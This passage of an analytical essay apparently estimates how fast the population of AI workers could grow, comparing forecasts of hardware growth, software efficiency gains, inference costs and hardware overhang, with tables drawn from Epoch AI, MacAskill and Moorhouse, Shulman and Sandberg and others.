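| Moderate, no feedback loop | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^11 | 12 |
| Rapid, feedback loop | 10,000 | 10^9 | 10,000 | 10^17 | 50 |
| Conservative, after parity | no growth | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^7 | 5 |
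| Aggressive, after parity | 1,000 | 10^7 | 10,000 | 10^14 | 25 |

For the rapid scenario, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 10^16 (40-fold a year) in its text and 10^17 in its table. The table's figure is the product of the factors it lists, so the text's figure looks like an error. The tenfold difference matters little at this scale.

Most of the gap between 10,000 and 10^11 comes from larger training runs rather than software. In the moderate scenario, physical compute, used for both training and inference, accounts for eight of the eleven factors of ten, and algorithms account for the other three. Software's contribution is easier to isolate in the conservative scenario, where training compute does not grow. Hardware alone gives a thousandfold increase there, and better algorithms raise it to ten-millionfold.

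MacAskill and Moorhouse's main conclusion, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, does not require software progress. In their growth model, total research effort must rise about 600-fold for this to happen. If AI and human effort start out equal and AI effort then grows only as fast as inference hardware, at 2.5-fold a year, the total rises nearly 5,000-fold over the decade. With software progress included, AI effort matches human effort sooner and the total exceeds the 600-fold requirement by much more. The conclusion depends more on whether hardware can keep growing at this rate for ten years and whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments.

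### One growth rate for chips, spending and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar forecast with a simpler calculation. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years, effective compute would be 10 billion times today's. For every AI system that operators can run now, they could then run 10 billion, which is more than one for each person alive. The two hardware factors alone give 3.75-fold growth a year, or about 550,000-fold in a decade.

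Recent chip sales suggest that Genewein and colleagues' hardware estimate is too high for current conditions. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which already includes both better chips and higher spending. Multiplying that by 3 for algorithms gives 7.5-fold growth a year, or about 560 million-fold over a decade instead of 10 billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues call the uncertainty considerable, however, and advise readers to look up current estimates of each factor.

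They also consider what happens if spending on hardware stops growing. Better chips and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. If only chips improved, cutting the cost 1.5-fold a year, the same job would still cost about $17 million after ten years. This is a good case for counting software, because it doesn't depend on data centres being built at the present pace.

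However, more effective compute does not necessarily mean more AI workers. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers might use much of it for AI research or for large simulations that generate training data.

### How much of the tenfold gain is software?

Both forecasts contain a factor of about 10, but the two factors measure different things. The one in *From AGI to ASI* already includes hardware growth, so multiplying it by 2.5 for new chips would count that growth twice. The one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is meant to measure only running efficiency, which a forecaster can multiply by hardware growth, but part of it reflects growth in training hardware.

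Effective training compute grows by 2.60 log points a year, of which hardware accounts for 1.50, or 58 per cent. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would make hardware's share slightly higher.

Larger training budgets can reduce the compute needed to run each AI worker. A developer can train a small model for longer until it matches a larger one, then run more copies of it on the same inference chips. This gain may be real, but it depends on more training hardware and ends when training budgets stop growing. A forecaster who counts it as software progress will wrongly expect it to continue through a chip shortage. The gain is also limited in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute saves about a factor of ten. Developers can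 make that saving only once per technique, which falls well short of a tenfold gain every year.

A tenfold gain in training efficiency may improve running efficiency only 3.2-fold because of how developers choose the size of their models. They get the most from a given training budget by scaling model size and training data in equal proportion. Training compute depends on size multiplied by data, but the compute needed to run the model depends only on size. If a new method lets a model half as large reach the same performance with half as much data, training compute falls to a quarter, while running compute falls only to a half. Running efficiency therefore improves only by the square root of the gain in training efficiency.

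MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this reasoning in a footnote, alongside a more favourable result. In experiments with a simple board game, Andy Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. Language models are much closer than a board game to the systems MacAskill and Moorhouse are forecasting, so the square-root rule seems the safer guide. If it holds, growth over a decade falls from 100 billion-fold to about 30 million-fold in the moderate scenario, and from 10 million-fold to 100,000-fold in the conservative one. Both totals are still far above the hardware-only count.

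### What falling prices measure

Using prices can avoid the conversion problem, because the cost of getting a fixed result is close to the quantity needed to count the population. The simplest measure is the price of a token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, roughly a fourfold drop each year. But models differ enormously, with listed prices ranging from $0.01 to $150. A falling median may reflect better models at the same price, or more small, cheap ones.

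Prices fall faster when performance is held fixed, but the estimates vary much more. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

Even at fixed performance, prices fall for several reasons. In the GPT-3.5 comparison, the older model had 175 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the newer one had 8 billion, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The compute needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model explains a factor of about 22 in the 500-fold fall. The remaining factor of 23 must come from cheaper chips, more efficient use of them, lower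 profit margins or some combination. Of these, only more efficient use of chips is software progress. The factor of 22 from the smaller model is about fourfold a year over the slightly more than two years between the prices.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the cost per token. Newer reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, looking only at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

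The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can run and sell, so that competition keeps prices close to cost. For these models, the yearly declines were 4.6-fold in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Most of the gap had disappeared, which suggests that competition explained much of the faster fall in mathematics. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, the declines were 3.2- and 3.3-fold.

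About threefold a year is therefore a better estimate of the software factor than tenfold, but it is imprecise. For the science questions, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also depends on considering only the most cost-effective models. Among all open models, Gundlach and colleagues found no improvement on the science questions after allowing for cheaper chips. They reason that cost-conscious users would choose the most cost-effective models, and an operator running millions of AI workers would do the same. However, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The first human-level systems would presumably start near the top of the range, so their running costs might fall unusually fast at first, which would favour faster growth.

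The threefold figure may still include some hardware growth, since a small model can perform well because it had a long training run or was trained on a larger model's output. Tadepalli combines the science result with three training-based estimates and arrives at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, though the sources differ by a factor of ten. Prices can also understate software progress. When rents for AI chips rise, as they did in 2026, a level token price hides a gain in efficiency.

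An example from MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrates the effect of these corrections. They imagine an initial population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers growing to outnumber the world's ten million human researchers and eventually its eight billion people. The table assumes that inference hardware grows 2.5-fold a year throughout.

| Yearly gain in running efficiency | Yearly growth of AI population | Years to reach 10 million | Years to reach 8 billion |
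|---|---|---|---|
| None, hardware only | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| 1.7, training algorithms under the square-root rule | 4.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 3, benchmark costs of open models | 7.5 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 10, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Adding a threefold yearly software gain to hardware growth shortens the time for the AI population to reach eight billion by almost seven years. A tenfold gain shortens it by only about two more. The objections to the factor of 25 are sound, but most of the disagreement with hardware-only forecasts remains. Even at threefold a year, software would contribute slightly more than hardware to the growth of the AI population.

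### Smarter systems instead of more of them

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that their factor of 25 a year is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out improvements in ability. Developers can use progress in training to build smarter models, and inference compute to let each model think for longer. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. If smarter models are similarly valuable, a few of them could do more than a large number of ordinary ones. They also leave out Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, add a further factor of three a year. Including it would raise the 25 to 75.

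Part of that extra factor would reduce the number of workers, since many of these improvements raise a model's performance by using more inference compute. Harder tasks often take more steps, and Epoch AI notes that the operator pays for those steps on every use. Training costs, by contrast, are spread over all users. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending on inference.

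With these costs, the number of frontier systems could shrink while the hardware grows. At the low end of the range, if the cost of a run triples in a year while computing gets 30 per cent cheaper, each run uses about 4.3 times as much compute. A stock of inference chips that grows 2.5-fold over that year can then handle about 40 per cent fewer runs of the newest model than the year before. The cost trends are based on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a decline is plausible.

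The argument about smarter models can still hold when the number of frontier systems shrinks. An operator who runs fewer, better systems could have kept running the old ones in larger numbers, and presumably switched because the new ones were worth more. If so, the number of systems that could be run at a fixed ability gives a lower bound on the value of the work. But calculating that number requires the right efficiency gain, and improvements in ability are not evidence that running costs fall tenfold a year rather than threefold.

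MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the advantage of ability over numbers with Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against a world team. Four strong players suggested the team's moves, and tens of thousands of participants voted on them. Voting is a poor way to combine so many players, and copies of an AI researcher could divide up the work instead. But if numbers are such a weak substitute for ability, the example counts against the 25-fold figure, because most of that growth is in copies at the same level of ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, and acknowledge that there is room to disagree.

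## The case that software arrives last and hardware waits for it

The hardware-only and combined forecasts both start with some number of human-level systems and multiply it each year. Neither explains the starting number, which depends on when the software arrives. If researchers finish the first human-level system years after hardware capable of running it exists, its owners can run thousands of copies immediately.

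Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, made this argument at a conference on computing and philosophy in October 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), is in the proceedings, and Sandberg summarised the talk on his blog the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in machine intelligence as AI systems improve their successors.

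### Why cheap hardware may not be enough

Shulman and Sandberg start from a "hardware argument" that they attribute to Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and others. In Sandberg's summary, the argument is that cheap processors with human-level power will exist by about 2040, human-level AI will follow within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion will occur by 2070. The published abstract allows only two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060.

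Sandberg finds the hardware forecast plausible, and finds it moderately plausible that human-level AI would cause an explosion, because its owners could copy it and run it fast. The weak step is from cheap hardware to human-level AI, because people could have cheap processors and still not know how to program them to that level.

He grants that better hardware has helped AI in chess, text processing and computer vision. It also let researchers use larger datasets, and the spread of computers drew more people into the field. But software improvements often produced the bigger jumps. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

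Sandberg infers from this that AI progress is slowed by steps that have to happen one after another. Algorithmic inventions are rare, and hiring more people does not speed them up much. 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Experiments also take time to design and run, and researchers can't plan the next one until they have the results of the last. If this is right, progress will be slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

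The billionfold comparison is weaker than it looks. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second for two of those four decades, so most of the extra capacity never reached them. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Computing Overhang* gives better-documented evidence that software matters. It cites a 2010 report by US presidential science advisers, which found that a standard production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. But this was a single well-defined problem that people already knew how to solve slowly, so the example shows that software can improve quickly, not that a missing idea will arrive late.

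Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is a counterexample, because slow hardware held it back. Dettmers (2015) recalls in *Brain vs deep learning singularity* that researchers had solid ideas in the 1990s but could not use them because computers were too slow, and that progress was rapid once they had graphics processors. Dettmers also describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that developers can write the software for human-level AI only after fast computers are available. Kurzweil expected brain-like computing power by 2020 and human-level AI by 2030, so the software would still come later, but the faster hardware would help developers write it.

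### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

The longer software lags behind hardware, the more hardware will be available when the software arrives. If hardware is the limit instead, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford to run it, probably on one of the largest computers in the world, and will have no spare capacity for a second copy. The AI population will then grow only as fast as they can add hardware, so an intelligence explosion would start at the pace of Moore's law.

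If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, the available machines can run many copies of the resulting AI, or fewer copies that are faster or larger. This situation is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) says it might amplify the impact of the first human-level AI.

Suppose a project can afford exactly enough hardware to run one human-level system today, but nobody has the software. If its hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the software arrives ten years from now, the project could then run 2.5^10, or about 9,500, copies. This calculation illustrates the scale of the effect and is not a forecast by Shulman and Sandberg.

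| Delay in software | Copies if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | Copies if only price-performance improves, 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 6 | 2 |
| 5 years | 98 | 8 |
| 10 years | 9,537 | 58 |

The table includes the last column because much of today's 2.5-fold growth comes from rising budgets, and budgets are rising because AI already works well enough to sell. If the crucial software were missing and AI kept disappointing people, investors might spend less. Cheaper chips alone would leave a much smaller overhang. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, so a laboratory with a constant budget would have gained room for about 37 copies over roughly nine years.

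Inefficient software would also shrink the overhang. If the first working program needed a thousand times as much computing power as the project had assumed, the hardware could run only nine or ten copies instead of 9,500. Later improvements could remove this inefficiency, but only as fast as programmers found them.

With or without the delay, a project would be running 9,500 copies in year ten, because it would own the same chips. But the delay deprives society and the economy of a decade in which they could have adjusted to one system, then six, then a hundred. In Hanson's growth model, investors build the first machine workers when owning one costs as much as a human wage. If computer prices halve every two years and the software is ten years late, a machine worker costs about 1/32 as much by the time it can do anything, and investors immediately want vast numbers of them.

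Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth explosion.

That last claim holds only if a single breakthrough completes the software. If the missing ideas arrive separately, and each lets AI take over a few more tasks, then each puts only part of the available hardware to use. The transition could then be late but fairly smooth, as in the models where AI automates the economy task by task.

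The reasons for expecting software to arrive late also give some reason to doubt that growth would be explosive once it arrives. If 10,000 researchers cannot do in a year what 1,000 do in ten, then 9,500 artificial researchers may not speed up AI research very much either. Running each copy faster would speed up the thinking, but it would not shorten a three-month experiment. The objection is weaker outside research, where 9,500 artificial accountants or programmers can do the work of the same number of human ones.

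### Should anyone try to prevent an overhang?

Sandberg considers the late, sharp version dangerous. Few institutions would be prepared, developers would have little time to make the systems safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt many to cut corners. He suggests preparing institutions for an unexpected breakthrough and mentions slowing Moore's law, though he doubts anyone would want to. Another option is to speed up brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain, in the hope that hardware would be its bottleneck. But if neuroscience were the bottleneck instead, emulations would have a hardware overhang too.

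Others later drew a lesson more convenient for AI developers, that they should advance AI as fast as possible so that the best systems always used most of the world's hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a pretty bad argument and says that racing ahead would be suicidal while researchers are so far from knowing how to align AI. Racing ahead also enlarges the stock of hardware it was supposed to keep small, because progress in AI over the last few years has attracted the money for more chips.

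People also use the term in other senses. In the discussion *Taboo "compute overhang"*, one participant uses it to mean the gap between how much intelligence the first human-level AI gets from its hardware and how much it could get from the same hardware after improving its own software. This gap could be large even if the first system arrived on time and used every available chip.

### Training leaves room for many copies

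Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that running the first system takes nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. For modern AI, the expensive step is training, which takes an enormous number of chips for a frontier model. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that those chips could run "millions" of copies.

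A rough calculation shows why the number is so high. Training a language model on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens over 90 days. The same chips, if used equally well, could then generate about 90 trillion tokens in 90 days, or one trillion a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per day, the figure Chan and colleagues use, that is enough to do the work of two million researchers. The true number might be several times lower, because chips usually run further below capacity when generating text than when training.

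This undermines the gradual half of the 2010 argument. Even if researchers build human-level AI as soon as hardware permits a big enough training run, they will have enough hardware to run a great many copies. Hardware growing 2.5-fold a year would take almost 16 years to go from running one copy to running two million. The need for training therefore creates as large an overhang as a software delay of that length would, whenever human-level AI arrives.

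It is also harder to tell whether hardware or software arrives last. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with a smaller training run, and developers with more chips can often make up for a worse algorithm. The 2010 argument assumes that researchers either have the software or lack it, but a language model's shortfall in performance can be described as either missing software or too small a training run.

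### How many workers could present hardware run?

Chan and colleagues' range of 2 million to 200 million researchers is an estimate of the current overhang at one company. They follow the method of Denain, Ho and Sevilla, who explain in more detail how such numbers are calculated.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimate how many tokens OpenAI produces a day in two ways. The first is based on hardware. In late 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44 per cent of them for inference. The inference chips could perform about 10^25 operations a day. A token from GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate, based on usage, is similar. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for business customers, that comes to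 20 trillion tokens. Their median estimate is 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Denain, Ho and Sevilla also looked at software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems against human professionals. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day's work would take between 800,000 and 8 million.

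| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, central | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Chan and colleagues, range | 10 trillion | 5 million to 50,000 | 2 to 200 million |
| Denain, Ho and Sevilla, speed of thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Denain, Ho and Sevilla, software tasks | 19 trillion | 8 million to 800,000 | 2.4 to 24 million |

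Denain, Ho and Sevilla combine the two methods to get a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The software tasks seem the better guide to research work, because they measure what a model uses to finish a job. They support the lower half of Chan and colleagues' range. But 10 trillion tokens a day is probably too low for late 2026, because OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

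The estimated number of AI workers that compute can support depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per worker. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimates 6.8 million worldwide, slightly fewer than Denain, Ho and Sevilla's median for OpenAI alone. It assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens a day, the same capacity would support about 39 million workers.

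The older method, which is closest to the 2010 argument, divides the available computing power by that of a brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips could run about 115,000 of them. Denain, Ho and Sevilla describe this as 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 60 times smaller. The real gap is about 20-fold, since a system that runs around the clock does three eight-hour shifts. With Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the chips could run over a million brains, and with AI Impacts' higher ones, between 340 and 12,000. On every one of these estimates, a single company already has more than enough hardware to run one human-level system, but nobody has yet built a system that can do everything a human researcher does, so the hardware needed to run one has arrived before the software.

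### What the first experts would cost to run

All this depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from Ord and GovAI, gives a reason to doubt it. Developers increasingly improve performance by letting models work longer on each task, so the same hardware can run fewer copies. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. Ord sees an advantage in this high cost, because researchers could study the systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy.

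Ord later looked for evidence in METR's data for *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). For each model, he divided the cost of completing a task by the hours a person would need. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Their hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks so long that it failed half of them. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. He also had data on only a handful of models, all since superseded. The steep rise in each model's hourly cost is more convincing than the dollar amounts.

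Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that high running costs do not last. Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, and the cost of matching any given model falls quickly afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimated that, very roughly, the cost of matching a given model falls five- to tenfold a year. In a newer Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

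These rates may not apply to human-level workers. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents. Cheaper chips also account for part of the fall.

If the first expert-level system costs 100 times as much to run as today's models, Chan and colleagues' central estimate falls from 20 million to 200,000, and their range falls to between 20,000 and 2 million. If software then cuts running costs to a third each year and hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the population returns to 20 million in a little over two years. High running costs would therefore spread Sandberg's overnight jump over about two years, which is still far faster than growth from hardware alone.

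### Chips that already have work to do

In 2010 Sandberg could imagine a software breakthrough that would run on machines built for other purposes. The chips in these estimates are already running AI, and customers want more of them. In April 2026 PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated* reported that TSMC seemed to be close to its maximum capacity and was unlikely to catch up with demand soon. OpenAI would need all its inference chips to run 7 million artificial workers, which would leave none for ChatGPT.

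Even 7 million artificial workers would be a small addition to the economy as a whole. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, about 500 times as many. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, the artificial workforce would take almost seven years to reach that size, or about three if software also became three times as efficient each year.

AI research needs relatively few people. Denain, Ho and Sevilla put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, not all of them researchers. Their median estimate is that OpenAI could run 70,000 artificial researchers on 1 per cent of its inference chips, and its customers would hardly notice the diversion. If each artificial researcher needed 100 times as much computing power as estimated, the same chips would support 700.

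## How much measured software progress depends on hardware

A forecaster who multiplies hardware growth by software progress assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate if hardware slowed down. Suppose that inference hardware and running efficiency both grow 2.5-fold a year, so the AI population grows 6.25-fold. If a chip shortage cuts hardware growth to 1.5-fold and software keeps improving at the same rate, the population still grows 3.75-fold a year. But if better algorithms bring gains only on ever larger machines, software progress could also slow to 1.5-fold, and the population would grow only 2.25-fold a year. After ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 165.

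### Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If one model needs 10^23 operations to reach a certain score, and a model released two years later needs 10^22, efficiency has improved tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early system, fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. They observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume in their factor of 25.

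For language models, researchers rarely have such a clean comparison. They need each model's training compute, score and release date, but developers often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some researchers plot the models that reached a given score and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls, often using only a few models. Others fit a statistical model to all the data, so their estimate depends on the equation they choose.

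### Why algorithms kept pace with chips

People suspected that software progress depends on hardware before today's language models existed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records for logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed integer programming (a kind of planning problem), and some forms of machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. These percentages compare gains on a logarithmic scale, so while chips became 1,000 times as fast, better algorithms added a further factor of between about 30 and 1,000. Most improvements were small, and together they formed fairly smooth curves.

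Hanson, who had seen an early draft, thought the similarity needed explaining. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he points out that huge companies with large research departments make chips, while small groups of specialists who copy one another make algorithms. He considers whether both improve quickly because they are digital, because engineers in both fields use better programming tools, or because better algorithms make better chips possible, but he doubts all three explanations. He prefers the idea that promising algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers can explore most of them only once hardware is fast enough. He later added a second possibility, that people already know algorithms that work better on large problems but have too much overhead for small machines.

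Hanson's explanation can be tested. When he wrote, individual processors had stopped getting much faster while parallel machines kept improving. He therefore expected slower progress in algorithms that work one step at a time, but not in those that split the work across processors. Once power limits slowed the improvement of parallel hardware too, he expected progress in algorithms to slow by a comparable amount. He also concluded that subsidies do more good in hardware research than in algorithm research, because the algorithms will come anyway.

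Similar growth rates in hardware and software are weak evidence that one caused the other, since rising spending on computing could have driven both. The rates also match only loosely, as Hanson quotes 30-year gains of 10^7 from hardware and 10^10 from software for simulations of many bodies attracting one another. Experiments can test his second possibility more directly by running old and new algorithms at several scales to see whether the gap between them widens.

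### Estimates from threefold to 20-fold a year

The threefold yearly gain in many forecasts comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, treating better algorithms as equivalent to more parameters and more training data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold gain (0.99 log points) each year.

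Newer estimates tend to be higher. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects them. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues put many models on a single capability scale and found a sixfold yearly gain with their main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold gains with two others. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a median of 16-fold, but his best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

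In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimate algorithmic progress at 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.6-fold.

These estimates all concern training. The closest evidence on running costs comes from *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach and colleagues measured the fall in benchmark costs after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Tadepalli gives this result half the weight in his pooled figure of 0.92 log points a year. He splits the other half equally among the estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a similar one for image recognition, and a much lower one of 0.09 log points that counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Without that last estimate, his pooled figure would be 1.08 log points, or almost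 threefold a year.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64, on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Position on a combined benchmark scale | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | A chosen level of capability | 16 to 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of task completed | 3.6 | 2 to 37 |
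| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | Score on science questions | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Several | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher tracks how little compute later developers need to reach a level already achieved. This catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Scher's measure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so gains that depend on a large training run are counted as software progress. Catch-up progress is the right measure for a forecaster counting copies of an existing human-level system, but someone has to train the larger model first.

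Some of the most extreme estimates of software progress come from sparse data. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. This gap is better explained by a difference in the quality of the two companies' software at the time than by a month of progress, which would extrapolate to a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, over a year. Statistical models usually assume that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reported.

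Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, including gains from training after the main run, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He finds this hard to believe because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He suggests two explanations: developers improved their data more than their algorithms, and a few older ideas became more valuable as training runs grew.

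### Retraining a decade of algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new kinds of language model. They describe an improvement with a function f(C), where a developer who needed compute C with the old method needs C ÷ f(C) with the new one. If f is always 3, a student with one chip and a company with a data centre both save two-thirds of their compute. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent and the company saves a larger share.

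They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. Their test model was a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error:

- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values stable, to an earlier point in each layer improved efficiency 1.87-fold.
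- Replacing a simple training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, with a newer one called AdamW improved it 1.67-fold.
- A newer way of representing word order improved it 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, improved it 1.17-fold.
- Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed it by less than 5 per cent.

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the newer choices together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss they would expect from multiplying the separate results. They compare reversing one choice at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse than it did in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. The pattern was the same when they compared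 a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that researchers used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while the separate results implied 21.7 times.

They did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. Adding published estimates for these three raises the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as much.

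To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. They found that the rest falls as a power of training compute:

excess error = a × C^(−α)

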